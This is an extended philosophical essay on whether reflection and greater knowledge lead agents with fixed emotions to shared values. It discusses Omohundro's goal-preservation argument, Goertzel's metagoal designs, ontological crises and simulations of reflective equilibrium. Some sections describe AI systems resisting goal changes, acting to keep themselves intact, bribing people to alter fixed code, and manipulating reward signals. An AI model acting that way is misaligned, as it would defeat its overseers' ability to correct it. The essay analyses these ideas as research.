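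If an agent's emotions all sped up along with its thinking, it would be like an ordinary person in a world that had almost stopped. A ten-minute conversation with a friend would feel like a week, and the agent would be bored almost at once. It might stop valuing its friends' company even though it had learned nothing bad about them.

A faster-thinking agent might also stop caring about the future. Suppose an agent does 1,000 years of thinking in each calendar year, and cares 5% less about a benefit for each year it has to wait. If it counts calendar years, a benefit due in a year keeps 95% of its value. If it counts years of thought, the same benefit is 1,000 years away and keeps 0.95^1000 of its value, which is less than a billionth of a billionth.

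Scaling is still the better way to hold emotions fixed. If anger kept its outside duration, Fred would do a thousand times as much thinking while angry, and we couldn't tell whether he changed his mind because he thought more or because he was angry for longer. Scaling also seems natural for a mind that runs on a computer, since a faster computer would speed up its emotions along with its thinking. Human anger, though, depends partly on hormones, which wouldn't leave the blood any sooner if the person thought faster. But if emotions scale, a fast agent and a slow one with the same rule may disagree about anything that requires waiting.

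### Why a final value might persist

Setting aside what it means to keep the same emotions, there is a well-known argument that an intelligent agent would keep the same final values.

The *orthogonality thesis* of the philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. Stuart Armstrong, another philosopher, has defended a narrower version about AIs that humans could build. People often confuse the thesis with the claim that an agent will keep its goals as it becomes more intelligent, but neither version implies this. Both are about which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible, so they allow an agent's goals to change as its intelligence grows.

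The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that any intelligent system has a fundamental drive to preserve its goals, because it is more likely to achieve a goal if it keeps pursuing it (reported in Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016, *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*). Bostrom later made a similar argument.

Imagine a machine that looks after a park and has one final value, which is the number of healthy elm trees. An engineer offers to change it so that it will care only about neat lawns. The machine predicts that if it refuses, the park will have 900 healthy elms, and that if it accepts, the park will have 200 elms and perfect lawns. It accepts a change *m* only if

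E[U | *m*] > E[U | no change]

where U is its *current* utility function, which gives a number to every outcome, and E is the average it expects. Refusing scores 900 and accepting scores 200. The lawns add nothing, because the machine doesn't care about lawns yet. It knows that it would be delighted with them after the change, but it doesn't care about that either. It refuses.

The machine would refuse most other changes of goal for the same reason, but not all. If a donor promised to plant and look after 1,000 more elms provided the machine changed its goal to lawns, it would agree, because accepting would score 1,200.

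The argument depends on which function the agent uses to judge a change to its goals. Everitt and colleagues mention the possibility that highly intelligent systems will change their goals to something easier to achieve. If the machine asked how satisfied it would be after each change, it would do best to want only at least one tree in the park, since that goal would take little effort to meet for the next century. But a machine that reasoned this way would care more about its own satisfaction than about elms. If it cares about elms, it has no reason to switch to an easier goal.

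The same reasoning applies to Ruth and to the Omar who is unmoved by suffering. If each were offered a pill that would give them the other's attitude to fish, Ruth would refuse because she would start hurting fish, and Omar because he would give up his Sunday fishing. If knowledge and speed only make them better at getting what they already want, both will keep their current values and they will never agree.

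### Goertzel's objections

Goertzel debated this in 2012 with Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that studied the safety of advanced AI. In the first part of the debate, Goertzel's example of a stupid goal was turning every molecule in the universe into an image of Mickey Mouse. Muehlhauser replied that a machine could pursue this goal very intelligently and, for Omohundro's reasons, would be unlikely to abandon it.

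Goertzel then proposed that a stupid goal is, roughly, one that a highly intelligent system would be very unlikely to end up with if it could interact freely with the universe and revise its top-level goals based on experience. But if Omohundro is right, such a system has a reason not to revise those goals, so the definition doesn't answer his argument.

Goertzel's objection about how real minds work is better. Pursuing explicit goals takes a lot of computation, so he thought any real mind might have to rely partly on unconscious processes that interact with the world in complicated ways. Such a mind could naturally drift away from some goals and toward others. He admitted he had no rigorous argument that it would drift away from the Mickey Mouse goal.

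Omohundro's argument is about what an agent would choose, but an agent's goals might also drift without it choosing to change them. The elm machine would refuse if an engineer proposed making it care about lawns, but its interest in lawns might grow slightly with every software update until it was too late to object. A clever machine would see this danger and try to prevent it. Whether it would succeed is an engineering question that Omohundro's argument doesn't answer.

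Goertzel also thought that Omohundro's argument relied on something like natural selection, with separate AIs competing for resources. He doubted that it would apply to a *mindplex*, a network of minds that are less separate than human ones. Muehlhauser answered that the argument applies to any agent that makes plans to achieve its final goals. He seems right, since the elm machine had no competitors and still had a reason to refuse.

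In *Muehlhauser-Goertzel Dialogue, Part 2*, Muehlhauser and Goertzel (2012) discussed Bostrom's views. Goertzel had little interest in whether any level of intelligence could *in principle* be combined with any goal. He proposed an *Interdependency Thesis*, which holds that real-world minds at different levels of intelligence are likely to have different goals. Bostrom had suggested that a superintelligence that cares only about calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one that cares about human welfare. Goertzel expected the pi-calculating machine to end up with a less idiotic goal. One reader objected that many humans are already obsessed with pi and happily spend their lives on it.

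Bostrom and Goertzel could both be right. If 999 of every 1,000 superintelligences that people might build would be kind, and the other would care only about pi, intelligence and goals would be closely related in practice and still separable in principle. But Goertzel needed more than a close relationship, because his thesis doesn't rule out that intelligence could just as easily go with goals that humans would hate.

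Muehlhauser said he still didn't understand why a system would decide that its own final goal was stupid. Goertzel thought it was naive to see superhuman minds as optimizers at all, and compared this view to a dog seeing a human as an "eating and mating power". He ended by admitting that both sides had much stronger intuitions than arguments.

In the 2026 podcast debate *Ben Goertzel Wants to Build AGI Even FASTER*, Shapira asked Goertzel about orthogonality again. Goertzel granted that it was probably true in principle but called it "dishonest and misleading" because nobody is going to build a mind at random. He said a random child wouldn't love him, but he had raised his own children in a specific way.

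He also said that he had tried and failed to convince himself that a superintelligence that started out nasty would become compassionate. He thought he could show fairly rigorously that a well-designed one that was already compassionate would probably stay that way. If values mostly last, a mind's initial values matter a great deal. Geddes, by contrast, thought that greater intelligence would lead any mind toward goodness.

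### Goertzel's designs for stable goals

Goertzel has been trying for more than twenty years to work out how a mind could rewrite itself without losing its goals. In an early essay on AI morality, he guessed that abstract values would last longer than specific ones (Goertzel, 2002). He thought minds naturally form what he called a *dual network*, in which the more abstract ideas have more control over the others. He therefore expected Yudkowsky's scheme to fail, because it put a fairly specific goal, being good to humans, at the top.

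Goertzel divided the values he wanted an AI to have into Easy and Hard ones. The Easy ones included creating new patterns and preserving old ones that had proved useful. Engineers could define these mathematically and wire them into the AI's sense of pleasure. The Hard ones involved life and happiness. A newly built AI would have no concept of either, so people would have to teach it these values through experience. He thought the Easy values were more likely to survive and that the Hard ones had "at least a prayer".

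Abstract values may last longer because more outcomes can satisfy them. A will that leaves everything "to good causes" can still be carried out after more changes in the world than one that names a particular cats' home, but the cats' home may get nothing. Similarly, an AI could still value new patterns long after it had stopped caring whether anyone was happy.

In 2008, Goertzel represented goals that refer to themselves, such as "help people and keep this goal", using *hypersets*, which are sets that can contain themselves. He treated self-modification as the repeated application of a mapping. He thought this made it plausible that some goals humans care about would survive self-modification, but he warned that he hadn't proved anything.

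The same week, he described a way human goals change, which he called *subgoal alienation*. Someone adopts one goal as a means to another and keeps it after the original goal is gone. For example, a man takes up running to lose weight. Years later he is thin and would hate to give up running. He has acquired a new final value without deciding to. If running has made him disposed to enjoy something he wouldn't have enjoyed before, his emotional structure has changed, and the case falls outside the puzzle. If he would always have enjoyed it and only had to discover this, his final values have changed even though his emotional structure hasn't.

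In *GOLEM*, Goertzel (2014) described a design that engineers could wrap around other AI systems, and argued informally that it might keep its initial goals while becoming radically more intelligent. He had already told Muehlhauser that the design might never be feasible to build.

Goertzel (2024), in *Metagoals Endowing Self-Modifying AGI Systems with Goal Stability or Moderated Goal Evolution*, took a different approach. He doubted that engineers could protect an AI's goals by making part of its code unchangeable, because an advanced AI could find ways around the fixed part, or bribe someone to change it. He preferred to give the AI *metagoals*, which are goals about how its other goals may change. One metagoal is to make each change smaller than the last:

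d(G(t + N), G(t)) < *c* × d(G(t), G(t − N))

G(t) is the AI's set of goals at time t, N is the length of each interval, d measures how different two sets of goals are, and *c* is a number below 1. Suppose *c* is 0.5 and the goals change by 8 units in the first interval. The next change must be less than 4 units, the one after that less than 2, and so on, so the changes add up to less than 16. If *c* is 0.9, they could add up to nearly 80. The AI's goals will settle down, but possibly far from where they started. Goertzel expected random events to keep the goals fluctuating slightly in practice.

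Goertzel used the *contraction mapping theorem* to argue that an AI with this metagoal would reach a stable state. Under this theorem, if a process always brings any two starting points closer together by at least a fixed proportion, repeating it moves every starting point toward the same final point. Goertzel argued that the AI would behave like this on average.

If that were true, a kind AI and a cruel AI would end up with the same goals, so at least one of them would have lost the goals it began with. The metagoal doesn't imply this convergence. It supports stability at most, because it makes each AI's own changes smaller but doesn't bring two AIs closer together.

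Goertzel presents his proofs as rough sketches and lists seven ways the argument could fail. For example, a system may have several stable sets of goals, or the AI may not put enough effort into the metagoal. Rare disasters may undo the AI's work, or the AI may gradually modify itself in ways that get around the metagoal. The measure d may also miss important changes. Replacing "all persons" with "all adult persons" in a constitution adds only one word but excludes children.

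He also considers *moderated goal evolution*, in which goals may keep changing as long as no single change is too large. This limits how fast an AI's values change, but small changes can still add up until its values are the opposite of what they were.

Goertzel suggests that an AI should keep its goals steady when it is too uncertain to change them safely, let them evolve when it can manage the process, and change them more freely if it persistently fails to achieve them. If a disease kept killing the elms, Omohundro's machine would keep trying to save them, while Goertzel's might eventually come to value lawns instead. Goertzel's machine is probably closer to how a person would behave, but it would lose some final values only because they were hard to satisfy, even if it had learned nothing that counted against them.

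By 2026, he told Shapira, he had convinced himself mathematically that a system above a certain level of intelligence could keep its goals stable, because it could simulate the effects of a change before making it. He couldn't prove the same for a system about as intelligent as a human. His team was experimenting with OmegaClaw, a much simpler agent that can rewrite its own code. It sometimes disabled itself, so the team had it test changes on a copy first. Testing on a copy can catch changes that break the agent, but a slight shift in its values would be much harder to notice.

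If Goertzel is right about the threshold, an agent's values are most likely to change early, before it understands itself well enough to protect them. Later improvements would preserve whatever values it had by then.

### Agents without a utility function

Unlike the elm machine, people can't give every outcome a number. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that no mathematical function could capture human values. Living things distinguish good from bad using many mechanisms, which evolved at different times and respond to different contexts. These mechanisms work mostly implicitly, and nothing combines their results into a single score.

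Someone with complex values could still have a utility function, since a function can be as complicated as we like. Dependence on context is a more serious problem. Suppose Ana would sacrifice her career for her son Daniel when she is at home, but would miss his birthday for a meeting when she is at the office. Her view of a change to her values could then depend on where she was when we asked.

She could still resist some changes. She would refuse a pill that would make her stop loving Daniel, both at home and at the office, without needing to calculate anything. So a weaker version of Omohundro's argument applies to people. They will usually reject a change if they can see it coming and it threatens something they love. This resistance doesn't protect the many values they hold less firmly, or prevent changes that happen too slowly to notice.

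The same paper argues that AI doesn't value its own survival, because it lacks the drive to maintain itself that living things have. That may be true, but Omohundro's argument doesn't require such a drive. The elm machine would try to keep itself and its goal intact purely for the sake of the elms.

### When the thing an agent values turns out not to exist

Even an agent with a perfect utility function may be unable to use it after it learns more. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent that knows classical physics and wants to keep part of a room at a certain temperature, which its programmers defined by the movement of atoms. The agent then learns quantum physics, in which atoms are not clearly defined objects and may not appear at all. Because its goal was defined in terms of atoms, it no longer knows what to aim for. De Blanc calls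 this an *ontological crisis*, because the agent's *ontology*, its model of what the world contains, has changed but its goal has not.

One way to avoid the problem is to define the agent's goal by what it perceives, such as a reward signal, since its senses stay the same when its theories change. De Blanc finds this unsatisfactory because the signal only stands in for what we want the agent to do in the world, and the agent may learn to manipulate the signal.

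He proposes translating the goal instead. In his example, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four squares and wants to stand at the right-hand end. It then discovers that there are five squares. A computer program looks for the match between the five new squares and the four old ones that lets each model predict the other's behavior as closely as possible. It matches the ends with the ends and splits the middle square about equally between the two old squares nearest to it. Each new square then gets the value of the old squares it corresponds to.

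| Square in the new corridor | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value if the goal was the right-hand end | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Value if the goal was the second square from the left | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

De Blanc's agent had the goal in the first row, and the translation works as expected. The second row applies the same matching to a different goal. But here, an agent that used to want one particular square would now be half satisfied in the square next to it, and it would be hard to say whether the agent still had the same final value. De Blanc describes his method as ad hoc and says it wouldn't be practical for large models.

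He also points out that humans face ontological crises. Marta puts flowers on her husband's grave every week because she believes his soul sees them and is glad. Then she stops believing in souls. When Omar learned that trout feel pain, he could work out what his hatred of suffering implied, but Marta's final value was her husband's happiness, and she now believes nobody is there to be happy. She might decide that she had really valued loyalty, or the memory of her marriage, or something that never existed. Another widow with the same love and the same new beliefs might decide differently.

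Omohundro's argument doesn't help Marta, because she would have to score her options by her current values, which don't apply to any of the options as she now understands them. The more an agent learns, the more often this could happen.

Her emotions might help, because she never needed a theory of souls to feel something at the grave. If she still feels tenderness there with her new beliefs, she has some reason to keep bringing flowers. The temperature agent has nothing comparable to guide it. But she may feel tender one week and foolish the next, and then she will have to decide which feeling to trust.

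## Whether reflection has a single end point

Marta feels tenderness at the grave, believes that nobody is there, and perhaps holds a principle about loyalty to the dead. Reflective equilibrium is the best-known account of how she might resolve any conflict among these. But another widow who followed the method just as carefully might reach a different conclusion, and so might Marta if she had started on a different day.

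### How the method works

The American philosopher Nelson Goodman first proposed the method as a way to justify rules of inference. Rawls later brought it into ethics to justify his theory of justice, as Beisbart and Brun (2024) recount in *Is there a defensible conception of reflective equilibrium?* In outline, it has four steps:

1. Collect your *considered judgments*, which are the ones you make when you can concentrate and which stay the same over time.
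2. Look for principles that would account for them.
3. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, revise one or the other.
4. Repeat until they fit together.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* quotes Rawls's view that people have considered judgments at every level of generality, from particular cases to first principles. A judgment, however general, is a view that someone actually holds, while a principle is a proposed summary of her outlook, which she may reject.

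*Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?* (Freivogel, 2023) gives an example based on the philosopher Judith Jarvis Thomson's work. Someone believes that a judge must not frame an innocent person to save five hostages from rioters. She also believes that a bystander may divert a runaway trolley so that it kills one workman instead of five, but may not push a man off a bridge to stop it. The principle "you must let five people die if saving them requires killing one" accounts for her views about the judge and the bridge, but conflicts with her view about diverting the trolley. She could change that view or look for a more complicated principle, and the four steps don't determine which she should do.

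This is *narrow* reflective equilibrium, which involves only judgments and principles. In 1979 the philosopher Norman Daniels argued for a *wide* form that also includes background theories, such as those about what a person is or how societies work. Omar could reach a narrow equilibrium in which causing suffering is wrong and fishing is harmless, but a good theory of animal pain would upset it.

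Wide equilibrium suits the fixed-emotions puzzle because an agent that learns far more will have better background theories, and two agents that know everything should have the same ones. Daniels hoped that including background theories would make moral disagreements more tractable. Michael DePaul, whom Freivogel quotes, thought wide equilibrium would bring people's moral views closer together but still leave a few that differ significantly.

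Rawls asked in *A Theory of Justice* whether everyone would reach the same equilibrium, but, as Freivogel notes, he refused to speculate about the answer.

### Two evenly matched considerations

Ines is still deciding how to vote on the dam. She finds two considerations fairly convincing:

- **A:** It is wrong to force people out of their homes for other people's benefit.
- **B:** The council should do whatever helps the most people.

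Suppose an agent starts with a confidence of 0.6 in each of two considerations, and accepts a consideration if her confidence in it is at least 0.5. Because the two conflict, accepting either one lowers her confidence in the other by 0.2.

| Order | First consideration | Second consideration | Her vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, then B | A at 0.6, accepted | B at 0.4, rejected | Against the dam |
| B, then A | B at 0.6, accepted | A at 0.4, rejected | For the dam |

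She keeps whichever consideration she meets first. Rechecking her reasoning won't change the result, because the one she accepted is still at 0.6 and the one she rejected is still at 0.4. Either result is stable, and she can reach either without making a mistake.

Order matters here because the considerations are closely matched. If she started with 0.75 in A, meeting B first would lower A only to 0.55, so she would accept A as well. That would lower B to 0.4, and she would reject B on rechecking it. She would end up with A alone in either order. If she always rechecks like this, order affects the result only when both considerations start at at least 0.5 but below 0.7.

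If Ines thought a thousand times faster, she could try both orders before the vote and learn that her conclusion depends on the order, which she might never find out at her normal speed. But she would have two results and need a rule for choosing between them. She couldn't keep the consideration she was more confident in, because she was equally confident in both. She could reject both, but she found each more convincing than not. Comparing them side by side would bring back her old problem of weighing a lost home against a new lamp. She could try to work out which rule is best, but her answer might also depend on the order in which she considered the arguments.

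Trying every order soon becomes impossible as the number of considerations grows. Ten considerations can come in 3,628,800 orders. If an ordinary person took one minute per order, trying them all would take almost seven years without sleep. A mind a thousand times faster would need two and a half days, but with twenty considerations it would need about 4.6 billion years.

Reflection may also have no end point. *A couple of quick points about "reflective equilibrium"*, a forum comment from 2013, raises the possibility that a person's conclusions might keep changing as she reviews arguments she has already considered. Suppose Ines rates three considerations, A, B and C, at 0.6 each. Accepting A lowers only B, accepting B lowers only C, and accepting C lowers only A. If she accepts A, she rejects B and accepts C. But accepting C makes her reject A, which restores B. She then rejects C, which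 restores A. She is back where she started, and thinking faster would only make her repeat the cycle more often.

### A formal model

It is hard to tell how common such problems are while "fit together" remains vague. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise*, Beisbart, Betz and Brun (2021) turned the method into rules that a computer can follow.

Their model starts with a fixed list of sentences about some topic, along with the negation of each sentence and the logical links between them. The agent's *commitments* are the sentences it accepts. They can't include a sentence and its negation, but they may contain a less obvious contradiction. Its *theory* is a set of principles taken from the same list, and it must be fully consistent. Three measures determine how good a combination of commitments and theory is:

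- *Account* is higher the more closely the theory's implications match the commitments.
- *Systematicity* is higher if the theory has few principles and many implications.
- *Faithfulness* is higher if the agent has kept more of the commitments it started with.

The overall score is a weighted sum:

Z = *a* × Account + *s* × Systematicity + *f* × Faithfulness

where the three weights add up to 1.

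The agent first holds its commitments fixed and chooses the theory that gives the highest score. It then holds that theory fixed and chooses the commitments that give the highest score. It repeats these steps until neither the theory nor the commitments change. This process always ends, because the score never goes down and there are only finitely many combinations to try. An agent that follows these rules can't go around in circles as Ines did.

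Beisbart and colleagues call a reflective equilibrium *full* if it also has the highest possible score and its theory implies all of the commitments and nothing else. In 500 runs from random starting commitments, 95% ended at a combination with the highest possible score, and 75% of those were full equilibria.

The weights can determine which views the agent ends up with. Suppose the person thinking about trolleys can either adopt the single principle about letting five people die and give up her view about diverting the trolley, or keep all three views as separate principles. The scores below are made up for illustration.

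| | Account | Systematicity | Faithfulness | Total if *a* = 0.55, *s* = 0.35, *f* = 0.10 | Total if *a* = 0.35, *s* = 0.10, *f* = 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One principle, one view given up | 1 | 1 | 0.7 | 0.97 | 0.835 |
| Three principles, no view given up | 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.79 | 0.94 |

She should give up her view about the trolley under the first set of weights and keep it under the second. Freivogel ran the model on the example with the first set, and it gave up the view. Beisbart and colleagues leave open whether the correct weights are part of the method, depend on the topic, or are up to each person.

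Even with fixed weights, there can be more than one best answer. In one example from Beisbart and colleagues, an agent starts with five commitments, numbered 1 to 5 here. Principle P implies 1, 2 and 3 and rules out 4. Principle Q implies 3, 4 and 5 and rules out 2. The two principles are inconsistent with each other but organize the five commitments equally well. In the run they describe, the agent first adopted Q, along with commitment 1 as an extra principle, and gave up 2. It then decided that 1 wasn't worth an extra principle and dropped it too, which left Q and commitments 3, 4 and 5.

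It could just as well have ended up with P and commitments 1, 2 and 3. The two results have only commitment 3 in common, and the choice between them was random. A small change in the starting point, denying 4 instead of accepting it, removed the tie and left P as the only best answer.

### How often simulated agents agree

Freivogel used this model to find out how often reflection has a single end point. He generated 13,000 random sets of logical links among seven sentences and gave each set two random starting points. He counted only full equilibria as end points, because results that fall short of the method's own standards aren't a fair objection to it. Nearly half of the 26,000 starting points never led to a full equilibrium.

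Of the 13,621 that did, 10,440 (77%) led to one end point. The others led to several from the same starting commitments, weights and logical links. In the model, an agent considers every possible theory or set of commitments at each step, so these agents diverged only because of ties, not because of the order in which they heard arguments.

Agreement between agents was less common. Freivogel compared 2,444 pairs of starting points that had the same logical links and each led to a single end point. Both starting points led to the same end point in 648 of the pairs (27%).

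Identical views are a demanding standard, so he also checked whether the agents could combine their views without contradiction. Only 7% of pairs could at the start, but 31% could at the end. Reflection also made 17% of the initially compatible pairs incompatible, usually because any theory that covered both agents' commitments was so messy that each agent preferred a neater one of its own.

The weights affected agreement between agents much more than they affected whether a single starting point led to one result:

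| Weights | One starting point leads to one end point | Two starting points lead to the same end point | End points are compatible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systematicity heaviest (0.35, 0.55, 0.10) | 83% | 34% | 57% |
| Main simulation (0.55, 0.35, 0.10) | 77% | 27% | 31% |
| Faithfulness much heavier, systematicity light (0.46, 0.10, 0.44) | 78% | 15% | 23% |

(The weights are for account, systematicity and faithfulness, in that order.)

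Freivogel thinks that systematicity promotes agreement because agents who want a theory that is both simple and wide-ranging have few to choose from. If brilliant minds like elegant theories, this helps explain why someone might expect them to agree. But an elegant theory can be wrong, and an agent that cares more about its original convictions than about elegance has no obvious reason to give them up.

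In another simulation, Freivogel used 30 sets of logical links and tried all 2,186 possible starting points for each. In a typical set, about 870 starting points led to a full equilibrium, and these led to only 22 different equilibria. So critics who suspect that the method would justify as many views as people start with seem to be wrong. However, for every sentence in all 30 sets, some end point included it and another included its negation, so reflection didn't settle any single question for everyone.

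We shouldn't treat the 27% as a forecast for people. Freivogel's agents had random starting points, while hardly anyone starts out thinking that torture is acceptable and gardening is wrong. He found that agents who started closer together tended to finish closer together, so people with similar emotions might too. But his agents already shared their weights and all their logical links, which real people may not. He also expects many more ties on realistic topics, which have a hundred sentences or more.

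His agents also never talked to each other. He suggests that people who discover they have reached very different equilibria should take this as a reason to reconsider, and some of them might then agree, but testing this would require a different model. *Assessing a Formal Model of Reflective Equilibrium*, a later report that compares the 2021 model with three variations, concludes that the choice of model should depend on its intended use.

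### Agents that meet one case at a time

Real people come across cases one by one and adjust as they go, rather than considering every possible theory at each step. *Convergence and Shared Reflective Equilibrium* (Baumgaertner and Lassiter, 2023) simulates ten agents who reason this way.

Each case has five features that are either present or absent, so there are 32 possible cases. A principle consists of a typical case and a tolerance, which is how far another case can differ from the typical one and still be covered. For some cases, the agent has an intuition about whether the principle should cover them. When an intuition conflicts with the principle, the agent can ignore the intuition, postpone the case, change the typical case, or change the tolerance.

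For example, suppose Ruth's typical case of cruelty has five features: the victim feels pain, is badly hurt, didn't agree to it and gains nothing from it, and the person responsible does it for fun. She counts anything with at most one difference as cruel, which covers 6 of the 32 possible cases. She then meets a case with two differences that strikes her as cruel. If she allows two differences, her principle will cover 16 cases. If she instead revises her typical case to leave out one of the two features the new case lacks, her principle will still cover 6 cases, but not the same 6. If she ignores her intuition, it will cover the same 6 as before. Each option resolves the conflict, but they lead to very different views about cases she hasn't met yet.

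When the ten agents started with different principles, they usually reached nearly ten different equilibria. They came much closer to agreement when they had the same starting principle, cases, case order, number of intuitions, ranking of features, and habits for resolving conflicts. Even then, they could end up disagreeing, because chance played a small part in how they resolved conflicts.

The agents diverged more when they had more intuitions, because each intuition was another chance to resolve a conflict differently. Making the intuitions systematic, so that a case seemed acceptable only if it had a particular feature, reduced the divergence only when there were few intuitions. This is a reason to doubt that richer emotions would lead people to the same values, since an agent that feels something about nearly every case has more conflicts to resolve.

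Baumgaertner and Lassiter may have made agreement harder than it needs to be. Their agents can't reverse a decision about a case once they have accepted or rejected it, so early choices permanently limit later ones. They use this rule to ensure that every agent reaches an equilibrium. A person with a thousand years to think could reverse some of her early choices, as reflective equilibrium normally allows, but she might also never reach an equilibrium.

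Baumgaertner and Lassiter suspect that agents who talked to each other would agree more often. They compare this to the law, where judges have to make their rulings consistent with earlier ones. But precedent makes judges agree partly by giving extra weight to whichever case came to court first. If an earlier court had decided differently, the judges might now agree on the opposite rule.

### Coherent but unreasonable

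Even if reflection has a single end point, that end point might be terrible. The philosophers Thomas Kelly and Sarah McGrath argued in *Is Reflective Equilibrium Enough?* (2010) that the method of reflective equilibrium is too weak to justify anyone's views. In their view, even if each person has only one equilibrium, people with different starting points could follow the method perfectly and reach different ones. Someone who started with unreasonable judgments could reach an equilibrium that was coherent but still unreasonable.

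Caligula's judgments and principles, for example, could fit together better than most people's do. If that coherence is enough to justify his views, then justification has little value.

Kelly and McGrath thought the method should start only from judgments that a person is justified in holding. This would exclude Caligula's judgments about suffering if they are unjustified, but we would need some way to tell whether they are, and the method was supposed to help with that.

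Knight doubts that we should start only from justified judgments, or even only from error-free ones. He also rejects requiring people to be confident in their starting judgments, because hesitant ones may capture something that matters to us on reflection. *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, an article defending the method, adds that we can't derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to rely on human judgment somewhere. That is a good reason not to expect a perfect filter, but it doesn't make Caligula's starting judgments more reasonable.

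Edward (2022), in *Against evil reflective equilibrium*, replies that Rawls already restricted which judgments could enter the process, and thinks that some of these restrictions protect against evil equilibria. They would probably exclude what Fred thinks about Steve while in a rage. They are less effective against Caligula, who can concentrate and has held the same views about suffering for years.

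Another reply is that coherence was never supposed to be enough. Baumberger and Brun require that enough of a person's commitments have some credibility apart from how well they fit with the others. A novel may be coherent, but we don't believe it without some independent reason. This requirement seems right, but it raises the question of what makes a moral judgment credible. If a strong and lasting feeling is enough, Caligula's judgments are as credible as Ruth's. Otherwise, something outside his emotional structure has to show that he is wrong.

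Kelly and McGrath also suggested that people who start from justified judgments might agree in the end. But in Baumgaertner and Lassiter's model, agents with the same intuitions, starting principle and order of cases could still diverge, which counts against this suggestion. So even if improving everyone's starting judgments made all the end points reasonable, there could still be more than one.

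### What a shared emotional structure would contribute

Suppose Ines has a colleague on the council, Vera, with the same emotional structure. Both learn everything about the dam, so they have the same background theories. They would be sure to reach the same end point if they also had the same starting judgments and standards of fit, and if the result didn't depend on order or ties. When some of these conditions aren't met, agents may still agree, as 648 of Freivogel's pairs did from different starting points, but agreement isn't guaranteed.

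If Vera and Ines had the same emotional structure, they would start with many of the same judgments. If they feel the same way about a flooded valley and a boy doing his homework in the dark, they will probably judge both similarly. But people also pick up judgments from parents, teachers and the law, and may keep some without feeling strongly about them. Even with the same emotional structure as Ines, Vera may have grown up hearing that public works always come first.

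Having the same emotions might also give Ines and Vera some of the same standards of fit. Some people can't stand exceptions to a rule, while others hate to give up a firm conviction just to make a theory tidier. If these are emotional dispositions, Ines and Vera share them and would probably make similar trade-offs between simplicity and their original convictions. But a dislike of exceptions doesn't determine whether systematicity should have a weight of 0.35 or 0.55, and in Freivogel's simulations differences of about that size greatly affected how often agents agreed.

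Having the same emotions wouldn't make the result independent of order. If Ines finds A and B equally convincing because of her emotions, Vera will too. If Ines hears from the valley first and Vera hears from the city first, they will vote on opposite sides.

Learning more could break the tie. If they found out that most families in the valley wanted to leave, A would be much weaker and both might vote for the dam. But learning more could also create a tie, for instance if Ines had been sure about B until she learned how few homes would get electricity.

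If a tie remained after they had learned everything, they could settle it with a rule they both accepted, such as tossing a coin. They would then vote the same way, but neither could explain to the people in the valley why the opposite vote would have been wrong.

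## What studies of people and language models show

No experimenter can give Ines and Vera complete knowledge of a dam, or a thousand years to think about it, so no study tests the thought experiment directly. But researchers have studied parts of it by giving people more information and measuring how their opinions changed, comparing good reasoners with poor ones, and testing patients who lost some of their emotions but kept most of their knowledge. In the model J = f(E, B, R), each study examines a difference in one or two of the terms, usually without holding the others fully constant.

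### A weekend of information and discussion

*Is Deliberation an Antidote to Extreme Partisan Polarization?* (Fishkin, Siu and colleagues, 2021) describes America in One Room, an event that tested whether people agree more once they have better information and have heard the other side. In September 2019, 526 registered voters from across the United States spent a long weekend in Dallas. They received the strongest arguments for and against 47 policy proposals, discussed the proposals in moderated groups of about 13, and questioned experts with opposing views. Before and after the weekend, they rated each proposal from 0 (strongly oppose) to 10 (strongly favor). A control group of 844 voters answered essentially the same questions but didn't take part.

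At the start, 26 of the proposals sharply divided Democrats from Republicans. By the end, the two parties' average ratings had moved closer on 22 of them, while the control group hardly changed. Fishkin and colleagues count 19 of the 22 changes as statistically significant.

| Proposal | Democrats' average | Republicans' average | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Admit fewer refugees | 3.30 → 2.39 | 7.05 → 4.72 | 3.75 → 2.33 |
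| Repeal the Affordable Care Act | 1.87 → 1.84 | 7.52 → 5.72 | 5.65 → 3.88 |
| Give every newborn a government bond | 6.82 → 3.51 | 2.68 → 1.35 | 4.14 → 2.16 |
| Adopt a Green New Deal | 8.10 → 7.94 | 3.50 → 2.96 | 4.59 → 4.98 |

Both parties became less keen on cutting refugee numbers, and the gap between them shrank because Republicans moved further. Both also turned against the bond for newborns, which Democrats had supported. If the voters had only been trying to be agreeable, you would expect each side to move toward the other's position. Moving in the same direction looks more like what Ruth and Omar would do if they read the same convincing study about trout.

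Even voters who started at 0 or 10 moved toward the other side, on average, on all 26 proposals. Someone who starts at 10 can only move down, so some of this would happen by chance, but these voters moved significantly more than similar voters in the control group.

Most of these changes probably concerned instrumental values. Democrats worried about the cost of some economic proposals, given the national debt, and about whether a $15 minimum wage suited every part of the country. A Democrat who stops supporting the newborn bond for such reasons may want poor children to do well just as much as before. The weekend is therefore better evidence that information helps people agree on means than that it helps them agree on ends.

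It is also unclear how much of the effect came from information. Fishkin and colleagues mention earlier events of this kind in which people who received only the information changed their opinions little or not at all. Talking to opponents seems to have mattered, and an agent that learns everything by itself wouldn't have those conversations.

The voters' feelings changed too. On a scale from 0 to 100, Democrats' warmth toward Republicans rose from 19 to 33, and Republicans' warmth toward Democrats rose from 20 to 35. These ratings fit two explanations. The voters may have kept the same emotional rule and learned that their opponents were nicer than they had thought, or three days of friendly company may have made them more disposed to like people who disagree with them, which would change E.

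The averages are limited evidence of agreement for two further reasons. They moved significantly closer on only five of the 21 proposals that had not sharply divided the parties. Two parties can also have the same average while their members disagree as much as ever. If half of each party rates a proposal 0 and the other half rates it 10, both averages are 5.

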